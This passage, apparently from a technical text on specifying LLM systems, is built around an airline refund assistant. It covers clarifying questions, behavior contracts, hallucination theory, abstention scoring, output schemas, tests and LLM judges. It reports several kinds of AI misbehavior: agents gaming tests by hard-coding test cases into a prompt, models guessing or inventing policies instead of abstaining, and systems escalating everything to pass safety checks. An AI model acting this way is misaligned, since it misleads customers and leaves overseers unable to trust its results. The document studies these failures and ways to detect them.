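| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop looks especially steep because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent that finds each of four gaps with a probability of 60% finds all four only 13% of the time. Most gaps became visible only during the work, and this result is more useful to anyone writing a specification. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. A single round of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

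Training can improve this judgment. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that addressed a real gap and penalized it slightly for irrelevant or repeated ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Newer models still differ widely in how well they do this. In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving digital ownership tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks, but Opus handled 11 of the 13 tasks that called for clarification and DeepSeek handled 6. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the totals alone don't show this difference.

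More questions are not always better, because each one takes up a person's attention. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked about four questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six right away and obtained only slightly more information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes the case where several agents rely on the same person for help. An agent that finds the missing detail in existing records leaves that person free to help the others. But an agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. The refund assistant should at least search the booking record before asking a customer for their flight date.

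### From a vague instruction to a behavior contract

A clarifying question can clear up one request, but an airline that handles thousands of refunds needs to write the answers down. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a format called a behavior contract, which adapts the preconditions, postconditions and invariants of ordinary software to agents. The preconditions include the evidence the agent needs and the authority of the person asking. The postconditions describe a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one exact output, and the invariants become prohibitions, which software outside the model enforces.

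Suppose the airline starts with the instruction "Refund customers who cancel soon after booking, and be reasonable about special cases." Its refund manager and an engineer might turn this into the following contract, which uses a shortened version of Song's format.

| Part | Rules |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The customer has signed in, and the booking record shows a paid, unflown ticket. |
| Acceptable outcomes | R1: If the airline received the cancellation within 24 hours of the booking, offer the full price paid, including the booking fee. R2: If it arrived later, decline and cite the rule. R3: If R7 or R8 applies, follow that rule instead of R1 or R2. |
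| Prohibitions | R4: Never offer more than the price paid, minus any earlier refund. R5: Never state a refund rule that is missing from the current policy. |
| Clarify | R6: If the message could refer to more than one booking, ask which one the customer means. |
| Abstain | R7: If the booking time, the cancellation time or the policy is unavailable, make no decision and tell the customer what is missing. |
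| Escalate | R8: If the customer mentions a death, an illness or a disability, send the request to a member of staff. |

The contract replaces "soon" with 24 hours. The word "received" matters because a customer may write ten minutes before the deadline and the assistant may not read the message until ten minutes after it. "Reasonable" is still undefined, so the contract sends cases that depend on it to a person. This makes the assistant's duty clear even though the airline hasn't decided what is fair.

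Song separates clarifying, abstaining and escalating because they have different causes. The system clarifies when the customer's request is unclear, abstains when evidence is missing, and escalates when the decision needs a person's authority. If the airline recorded all of these as "unresolved", it could not tell whether it needed a better request form or a more dependable booking system. The contract also leaves out prompts and the names of models and tools, so engineers can shorten a prompt or replace a model without changing the rules. Each rule keeps its number permanently so that tests and traces can refer to it.

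The contract above still doesn't set an order for R6 and R8, which both apply when a customer with two bookings mentions a death in the family. The airline could find such conflicts by having several models apply the contract to the same set of messages and comparing the actions they choose. In this case, it would probably want the assistant to ask about the booking first, since the member of staff will need to know.

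Song's two case studies illustrate the format but, as Song acknowledges, are not controlled experiments. One tests a small program that allocates electric power among data centers and involves no language model. The other uses invented numbers to describe an agent that approves product reviews. Neither shows that agents with contracts make fewer mistakes than agents with good prompts. The format also requires time from people who know the business, which Song considers scarcer than engineering time. Song advises starting with one contract for one important decision.

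### Whether models can write the specification

A language model can produce a table like the one above in seconds. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such specifications are. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe 11 software systems used to run large online applications and five kinds of data center hardware. Each specification had to list, with references, what the system achieves and what it requires or rules out. The researchers then compared it with an expert's version.

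The model's hardware specifications matched the expert's almost perfectly. For software, Sahu and colleagues report a failure rate of 43%. This is the share of individual properties that were wrong, though a reader could easily take it for the share of whole specifications that failed. By the paper's own table, 20 of the model's 45 properties were wrong, which is 44%. The rate doesn't count another 22 properties that the expert included and the model missed. The results are worse for whole specifications, since only two of the 11 were free of both errors and omissions. But the model also found 14 correct properties that the expert had left out, so it would have been useful for checking the expert's work.

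The errors came with references and sounded plausible. For example, the model ruled out using Linkerd, which manages traffic between services, together with Docker, which packages software to run in isolation, but its source described a conflict between only two particular versions. Hardware makers publish data sheets, but information about software is spread over blogs and forums and is often out of date. The study covers one model, and newer ones may search more carefully. But a better search won't help with the refund contract, because the airline has never decided whether the booking fee counts.

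Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described a similar problem in a talk included in the seminar report by Chechik and colleagues. He gave people and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. In his preliminary results, the agents wrote documents in the correct form but settled details too early and lost track of the context. He called these documents "specifictions". The same thing happened with the program that counted "The", where the model chose one reading without saying so. Such a choice is harder to spot in a formal specification because it looks deliberate.

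It is safer to have models propose requirements and people choose among them. Yang and colleagues built their own list this way. GPT-4o extracted requirements from existing prompts, suggested ways the task could go wrong and examined faulty outputs, and then three people selected the requirements that mattered. An airline could ask a model to draft the refund contract and list every choice it made, such as including the booking fee, and then have the refund manager approve or change each one. The list will probably be incomplete, but comparing drafts from several models would reveal some of the missing choices.

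## Specifying what the system does when it does not know

Rule R7 of the airline's contract requires the refund assistant to make no decision when it lacks the booking time or the policy. Language models often break rules like this by answering without the information they need. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and how to prevent it depends on the cause.

Stoica and colleagues attribute hallucination to the ambiguity of tasks stated in ordinary language. For the Air Canada chatbot, they propose specifying policies for verifying its answers and having it ask customers what they mean. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead attribute hallucination to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing.

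An experiment favors the second view. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The question has one reading and one right answer, and the prompt included an instruction for when the model did not know.

Stoica and colleagues could reply that this question, like the one about the longest river, lacks a solution specification. That explains how a false answer escapes notice, but not why the model produced it. The same model also failed a question that is clear about both what it asks and how to check the answer. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, when the correct answer is 1.

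Ambiguity still causes another kind of error, which Kalai and colleagues deliberately leave out of their theory. For example, a user might ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about cellphones. Clear rules help to stop the airline's assistant from applying the wrong policy, but they don't stop it from inventing one.

### Why training produces false statements

Developers first train a base model to predict a large body of text, then adjust its behavior in post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make some false statements even if the training text contains none. They do this by showing that a model that generates valid text can also be used to recognize it, so whatever makes recognition hard also causes errors in generation.

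Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. The training text comes from a distribution p that assigns zero probability to E. The model's distribution is p̂, and err is the share of its output that falls in E.

Now consider a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from p and half are errors picked at random from E. To use the model as a classifier, we accept a text x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts. The share of items that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. The result is:

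err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the gap between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the accepted texts. This gap should be small in a base model, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The proof covers two kinds of classifier error. First, the classifier may accept a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Second, the classifier may reject valid texts. If these have total probability r under p, they make up r/2 of the test. Unless δ is large, rejected texts also make up about r of the model's output. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that rejected output, because the model generates each rejected text with probability at most 1/|E|,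 so the rest must be false.

Suppose a model learns the birthdays of 1,000 people who come up equally often, but its training text includes only 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, ignoring leap years. A well-fitted model repeats the 800 birthdays correctly and spreads the other 20% of its output evenly over every date for the remaining 200 people. Each of those statements has a probability just below 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones, and err_iiv is 10%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because 364 out of every 365 guesses about those 200 people are wrong.

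Nobody can count the facts that a real training text leaves out, but the number that appear exactly once gives an estimate. This follows an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that if many items in a sample appear only once, the next item is fairly likely to be new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is approximate because their full theorem subtracts terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million.

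Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. The theorem already allows for such answers, but a base model learns to give them as often as the text does for that kind of question, rather than when it lacks the fact. If obituaries always state a date of birth, the model will state one too, even when it lacks the correct date.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Some hallucinations have other causes. Models have often invented references to publications, although real references tend to appear many times in training text. In the letter-counting case, the model processes "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the individual letters hard to count. A later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can eliminate errors like this one, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was not in the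 training data.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that common tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score an abstention below an answer with factual errors.

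Ranking models by accuracy alone can make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% right against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t). This is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

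| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | With t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | With t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 paper.)

The airline can work out its threshold, t, from its costs. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out that, compared with a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t). An error therefore loses four times as many points as an abstention at t = 0.75 and ten times as many at t = 0.9. If it costs the airline $8 for staff to handle a request and $200 on average to correct a wrong answer, an error costs 25 times as much as an abstention, so the threshold should be 0.96.

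Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Stating the rule also makes the test a better specification. If the penalty for an error isn't given, the right response for a model that is unsure of the answer is undefined, even when the question itself is clear.

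They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested each model with a simple safeguard, in which it answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard prevented many errors but lowered every model's accuracy; Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%. With open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the safeguard never abstained and instead picked the better of the two answers, so the gain there did not come from abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

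The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile can depend on the scoring rule. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise test scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. This is less of a problem for a compound system, since the airline writes the prompt and can state in it how serious an error is.

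### Knowing more and guessing less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that penalizes errors. The original set has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if confident. Each question is designed to have one right answer, so wrong answers are hard to blame on ambiguity. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was rewritten to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

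The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses a penalty of 1. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which include wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give a fully correct answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

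On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The page lists Fable's accuracy, Carbon's hallucination rate and both net scores. The other figures below are approximate and follow from the definitions.

| Model | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if each error cost 9 points |
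|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 | 18 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but it usually guesses when it doesn't have the answer. It scores higher than the other model when errors carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 9 it scores far below a model that never answers. The last column assumes that both models would behave the same way under the harsher rule, though they might abstain more if the prompt stated it.

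The hallucination rate can also mislead in the other direction. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 abstention would have a rate of 80%, while one that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon, another model in Carbon's family, has the lowest rate at 4%, but that doesn't show how many questions it can answer. A developer needs the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

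Models have improved a great deal on this benchmark. When it launched in late 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, yet the best score is now 54.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though some researchers argue that it is inevitable for all language models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. By their theorem, such a system no longer matches the training text as a base model does, so its δ must be large.

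*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input. It is more useful to ask how many inputs the system can be guaranteed to answer correctly.

Related theoretical work studies the trade-off between avoiding false output and keeping breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid output. In the basic setting, an algorithm is given examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. An algorithm that stays close to the examples makes few errors but leaves out much of the language, while one that ranges more widely will sometimes produce invalid strings. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for many collections of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or miss part of the valid range.

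More recent results suggest that this trade-off varies from case to case. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that hallucination makes breadth possible and that an algorithm can minimize hallucination but not eliminate it. But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of languages for which no amount of hallucination improves breadth. A high error rate therefore does not by itself show that a system has gained breadth in return. These theorems concern abstract languages and are of little use for predicting how often a particular product will be wrong.

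The refund assistant needs only a narrow range of facts. It has to word its replies to suit many different messages, but the policy contains a limited number of rules, and the airline loses little if the assistant sends an unusual case to a person. Such caution does more harm in a system that proposes research ideas, because an idea that turns out to be wrong may still have been worth considering.

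### Whether a model's confidence is good enough to act on

An answering threshold works only if the model's confidence tracks its chance of being right and the system acts on that confidence. Several studies from 2026 found problems with both, mostly in small models.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for errors in the prompt. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. On hard benchmarks, their average scores fell below zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) shows why agreement between confidence and behavior can mislead. Two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, mostly acted in line with their stated confidence, but only because it was almost always above the threshold for answering and they almost always answered. Another model, SmolLM3,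 often stated a confidence of exactly 75.

A model may contain better information about whether it can answer a question than its answers reveal. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models just before they produced their first word, comparing the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that would begin an abstention. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the answering word still scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that used a few of the model's internal components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

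A separate component can also decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, averaging results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. When the prompt stated the threshold, the model answered 79% of questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, and 43% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the model's own estimate of whether each answer was true released 20%, of which 23% were wrong. A selector trained on 2,000 trivia questions released more answers than the filter (31%) and had a lower error rate (14.5%).

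The selector did not transfer well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. It released answers to only 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong, so it scored worse than always abstaining. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected, but correcting the cases a person reviewed did not bring the score above zero. An airline shouldn't assume that a confidence score that works on trivia will work on refund questions. It would need to set the cutoff using its own past requests and recheck it after changing the model or the policy.

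A system can also be too cautious. At the 0.85 threshold, the simple filter released just two of 2,000 trivia answers. Both were right, but a product that answered so rarely would be useless. Song therefore separates appropriate abstentions, where evidence was missing, from avoidable ones, where the system had the evidence and authority to act. A limit on avoidable abstentions prevents an agent from passing its safety tests by sending every case to staff. Checking that limit for the refund assistant means sampling the cases it declined as well as the ones it answered.

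### When the policy lookup fails

The assistant should not rely on a confidence score when it has no evidence. Suppose a customer wants a refund because the airline moved a flight by five hours, and the policy search times out. The drafting model's confidence may be 0.97, above the 0.96 threshold, based on what airlines usually do, but the model has no evidence of this airline's rule.

The assistant could go wrong in two directions. It might promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or it might tell the customer that no rule covers schedule changes. The second reply sounds cautious, but it is also a hallucination if such a rule exists. Song's method avoids this by treating missing evidence and a verified negative as different results, and by recording one of four statuses for each lookup. Applied to this case, they look like this:

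| Status | What happened | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The search returned the current rule on schedule changes. | Apply the rule. |
| Empty match | The search worked but found no relevant passage. | Send the request to staff, unless the airline has established that this search would find any rule that exists. |
| Lookup error | The search timed out. | Try again, then say that the policy is unavailable and make no decision. |
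| Stale | The search returned last year's policy. | Look for the current version, then do the same as for a lookup error. |

The empty match is the hardest to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the search covered. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) states that a claim of absence must match the scope of the source checked. If the airline looks up a booking number in a complete database and finds nothing, it can conclude that no booking has that number. Finding nothing for "moved flight" in a collection of policy documents is much weaker evidence that no rule exists, since the rule may use the words "schedule change" or be in a document that nobody added.

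Software can report only some of these failures. According to research cited in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents tend to treat an empty result as data, and an explicit error flag stops them from making up an answer when an ordinary tool fails. But a search tool usually returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them is relevant, and it can't flag this failure because it can't detect it. The airline should therefore make the retriever report timeouts and document dates, and separately check whether the passages address the customer's situation.

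An agent may also try to work around the failure. If the policy search is down, it might find an old copy of the airline's rules on a travel website and present the answer as certain. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does not count this as abstaining. To abstain, the agent has to report that a necessary tool failed and say that it can't produce a reliable result.

The airline can now make R7 more precise by defining "unavailable" to cover a lookup error, a stale document and a policy search with no relevant match. Ordinary code should block payment in all of these cases, regardless of the draft's content. Customers will sometimes push back, so the airline should test its assistant on two kinds of pressure. In one of Song's test scenarios, the user demands a best guess after hearing that a policy is unavailable. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests agents with a requester who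 claims that someone has already checked the missing record. A customer who writes "your colleague already approved this" has not supplied the policy, so the assistant should still make no decision.

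## Choosing how outputs will be checked

Ordinary code can catch some of the refund assistant's mistakes, such as a refund larger than the fare. Catching others, such as a reply that misstates the policy, requires a reader who understands both texts. Developers usually run the code checks first because they use fewer resources, and a draft that fails one doesn't need to go to a reader.

### Output schemas

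An output schema lists the fields an output must contain and their types, often in a format called JSON. The airline could require the drafting model to return a decision ("refund", "decline" or "escalate"), an amount as a number, the rule it applied and a reply to the customer. The payment tool can then read the amount directly instead of searching a paragraph for it.

A developer can request this format in the prompt and reject any output that doesn't match. Constrained decoding instead prevents mismatches. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose that, in a single step, a model picks the right amount 60% of the time, a wrong amount 20% of the time and something unreadable 20% of the time. Removing the unreadable options raises the share of right amounts to 0.6/0.8 = 75%, but it also raises the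 share of wrong amounts that look valid from 20% to 25%.

Format errors can cause many of a multi-agent system's failures. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that they caused 57% of failures on competition mathematics when AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, ran on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The share was 53% on a broad knowledge test and about a fifth on graduate science questions. Newer models follow formats better, and constrained decoding prevents most of the remaining errors. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks and found that every output matched its schema with constrained decoding, compared with as few as 79% without it. Very large schemas are harder. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that six models produced no valid output for financial filings with 369 fields.

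An output can have a valid format and still contain false values. Stoica and colleagues note that structured outputs typically describe syntax rather than meaning. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search and an email. The smallest model only ran the search, which the schema allowed. Another model did both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models make the same kind of error. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from documents. Almost all the outputs matched the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American". But annotators checking by hand also found many errors in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), where they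 changed 272 of 858 values that GPT-5-nano had extracted, although every output matched its schema.

### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Some studies suggest that constrained decoding also causes errors. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid, but 91.5% were right when only the prompt asked for the format, compared with 48.0% under constrained decoding. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

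*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) seems to rule this out. It proves that removing invalid tokens can't make the right answer less likely, provided the schema allows that answer and the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same. In the paper's tests, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat ordinary decoding. Also restricting the content, for instance to exactly four letters, improved results by up to 17.4%.

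According to their proof, a constraint should change nothing if every output already satisfies it. So Ray's decoder may have blocked some outputs that the validator would have accepted, such as the same fields in a different order, or the two setups may have differed in some other way. Developers should measure accuracy with the constraint on, even if it should be harmless in theory.

Asking for a format in the prompt can do more damage than the decoder does. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free text with four formats on six open models. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the prompt alone was enough to cause it. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format.

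For models that do lose accuracy, the best remedy is to let them reason in free text before filling in the fields. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), this raised the share of a one-billion-parameter model's school mathematics answers that were both correct and valid from 15% to 39%. It uses extra tokens, but the refund assistant's replies are short.

### Rules and records

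A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot once agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. Stoica and colleagues suggest requiring every offer to meet a minimum price, a postcondition that ordinary code can check almost instantly. For the refund assistant, code can read the booking record and block any payment above the limit in R4. Code can also check preconditions before the model runs, such as whether the customer has signed in.

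Such rules miss wrong answers within the permitted range. If a customer cancels a $300 ticket after three days, a $300 refund breaks R2 but stays under the limit in R4. Code could catch this by comparing the booking and cancellation times, but it would then have worked out the right refund itself, leaving little reason to let the model propose one. Song recommends using a conventional rules engine for any decision that follows an explicit business rule. The model would still interpret the customer's message and write the reply.

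Code can also compare parts of the reply with a trusted record. After a lawyer submitted a ChatGPT-written brief that cited fictitious cases, checking each citation against a case-law database became an obvious safeguard. The airline could make the model quote the rule it relies on, then have code search the current policy for those exact words. This catches invented rules, but a reply could still quote the 24-hour rule correctly and misapply it to a flight that the airline itself cancelled.

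To catch that error, a checker has to decide whether the source supports the claim. One method splits the reply into single statements and marks each as supported, contradicted or missing from the source. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a model that checked hospital summaries this way and agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. But a wrong reply will still pass if it matches an outdated source.

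### Trial runs and tests

When an output is a program or an action, running it shows effects that are hard to spot by reading. Developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment. The airline could let the assistant refund a ticket in a copy of its booking system, then check that the balance changed once and by the right amount. The test would reveal crashes, double payments and changes to the wrong booking.

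The copy has to respond as the real system would. Replaying recorded tool responses in a fixed order is simple, but Song points out that it fails if a new version of an agent requests the same information in a different order, so Song uses mock tools that match each response to the request. Recordings still can't show what would have happened after an action that the old version never took. A trial run also needs an expected result, because an action can run without errors and still be wrong, as with the 180-minute meeting.

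Tests supply expected results for chosen cases. Language models can write them quickly, but developers often generate a program and its tests from the same prompt, which can hide a mistake. Suppose an airline's prompt says to refund customers who cancel "within a day" of booking, and the model takes this to mean the same calendar day. It writes a program that follows this reading, and a test in which a customer who books at 23:00 on Monday and cancels at 01:00 on Tuesday gets no refund. The test passes, although the airline meant 24 hours and the customer cancelled after two. More tests based on the same reading would pass too.

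Generating the tests in a separate session helps with random mistakes but may not help here, because a fresh copy of the model can misread the phrase in the same way. It is safer to generate the tests from the contract, which specifies "24 hours", and have the refund manager confirm the expected results for a few cases near the deadline.

### Passing the tests without meeting the intent

Even correct tests can become unreliable once a system is optimized to pass them. Suppose a coding agent keeps revising the refund assistant's prompt until every test passes. It might add "refund $300 for booking 1047" because that booking appears in a test. The assistant would pass, but its prompt would still lack the general rule. Satisfying a written measure without achieving its purpose is called specification gaming.

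*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a way to build agents from tests and measure this problem. A developer writes a specification that lists the agent's tools, its policies in order of priority and a decision tree. One coding agent turns the specification into tests and must be able to cite a clause for each expected result. A second coding agent revises the prompt until the tests pass.

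The second agent sees only 40% to 70% of the tests. The hidden tests, kept in separate storage that the agent can't read, include reworded requests, boundary cases such as an order exactly at the refund threshold, and pairs of inputs that differ in one condition. Once the prompt passes the visible tests, a third coding agent writes faulty variants of it, such as one that skips identity checks. If a faulty variant also passes, the visible tests are missing a check for that fault.

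As a last safeguard, Rehan changes the requirements, for example by adding a tool or making a policy stricter. The second agent updates the existing prompt using only tests for the new version. Rehan then runs old tests that the agent didn't see during the update, to check whether behavior that should have stayed the same has changed.

Rehan applied the method to four agents, which handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Each agent had an original and a changed specification, and Rehan ran the process three times for each specification, making 24 runs in total. Rehan used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

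| Result | Original specification | Changed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed all visible tests | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hidden tests passed | 97.3% | 77.7% |
| Faulty variants caught by visible tests | 95.9% | 100% |
| Old behavior preserved | Not applicable | 97.2% |

Only the first row includes the failed runs, so the other rows overstate how well the whole process works. Still, the hidden tests caught an agent that passed every visible test but only 51% of the hidden ones. A team without hidden tests might have released it. The faulty variants also exposed gaps in the visible tests, which in one run passed a variant of the data agent that made up numbers. In some failed runs, getting one test to pass kept making another fail, which pointed to ambiguous wording in the specification.

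Hidden tests and faulty variants measure gaming but don't prevent it, since neither affects how the second agent revises the prompt. They also don't protect against the coding agent misreading the specification, because that agent writes both the visible and hidden tests. Rehan lets developers attach examples to vague terms, but someone has to notice that a term is vague.

The experiment doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes, because Rehan didn't test them separately. People also had to be ready to write some tests themselves, since the model tended not to produce the abusive messages needed to test abuse detection. The process usually cost $2 to $3 and took 30 to 60 minutes per version, so a team could afford to repeat it whenever a policy changes.

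### Checking each step

The assistant might correctly decline a late cancellation without looking up the policy. Checking each step in the trace would catch the skipped lookup, but checking only the final answer would not. Some of these step checks need only code. For example, Rehan's tests examine which tools an agent called and in what order. Formal languages can express rules of this kind exactly.

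Checking the steps also helps show why a system failed. Huang and colleagues studied a tool-using system that failed 66% of GAIA tasks. They attributed 45.0% of these failures to errors in tool use and 36.7% to wrong final answers. A developer who saw only the overall score might try to improve the model's reasoning when tool use was the bigger problem.

Other steps require judgment, such as deciding whether a policy passage applies to a customer. Checking every such step is expensive, and false alarms accumulate. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 18% of flawless ten-step runs. Requiring a particular order of steps can also rule out a different approach that works just as well. The check should rely on tool calls and their results where possible, because a model's written explanation may not match how the model reached its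 answer.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives an output and a set of criteria, and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. It can assess qualities that code can't, such as whether a reply is clear, but its value depends on which mistakes it makes.

Suppose the refund assistant's drafting model is right 90% of the time, and its judge accepts 95% of correct drafts and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 900 are correct, and the judge accepts 855 of them. It also accepts 30 of the 100 wrong drafts. The error rate among accepted drafts is therefore 30/885, or about 3.4%, compared with 10% among all drafts. However, the judge also rejects 45 correct drafts.

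Now suppose the judge tends to miss the same errors as the drafting model, perhaps because both use the same underlying model, and rejects only 30% of wrong drafts. It accepts 70 of the 100 wrong drafts, so 70 of the 925 accepted drafts, or about 7.6%, are wrong.

The usual measure of a judge, its rate of agreement with experts, hardly shows this difference. Cohen's kappa (κ) shows it better because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. The table assumes that the experts are always right.

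| Judge | Wrong drafts rejected | Agreement with experts | κ | Errors among accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every draft | 0% | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| Few shared blind spots | 70% | 92.5% | 0.61 | 3.4% |
| Many shared blind spots | 30% | 88.5% | 0.28 | 7.6% |

A judge that accepts every draft would agree with experts more often than the judge in the last row, even though it would catch no errors. The airline should therefore measure separately how many correct drafts its judge accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects.

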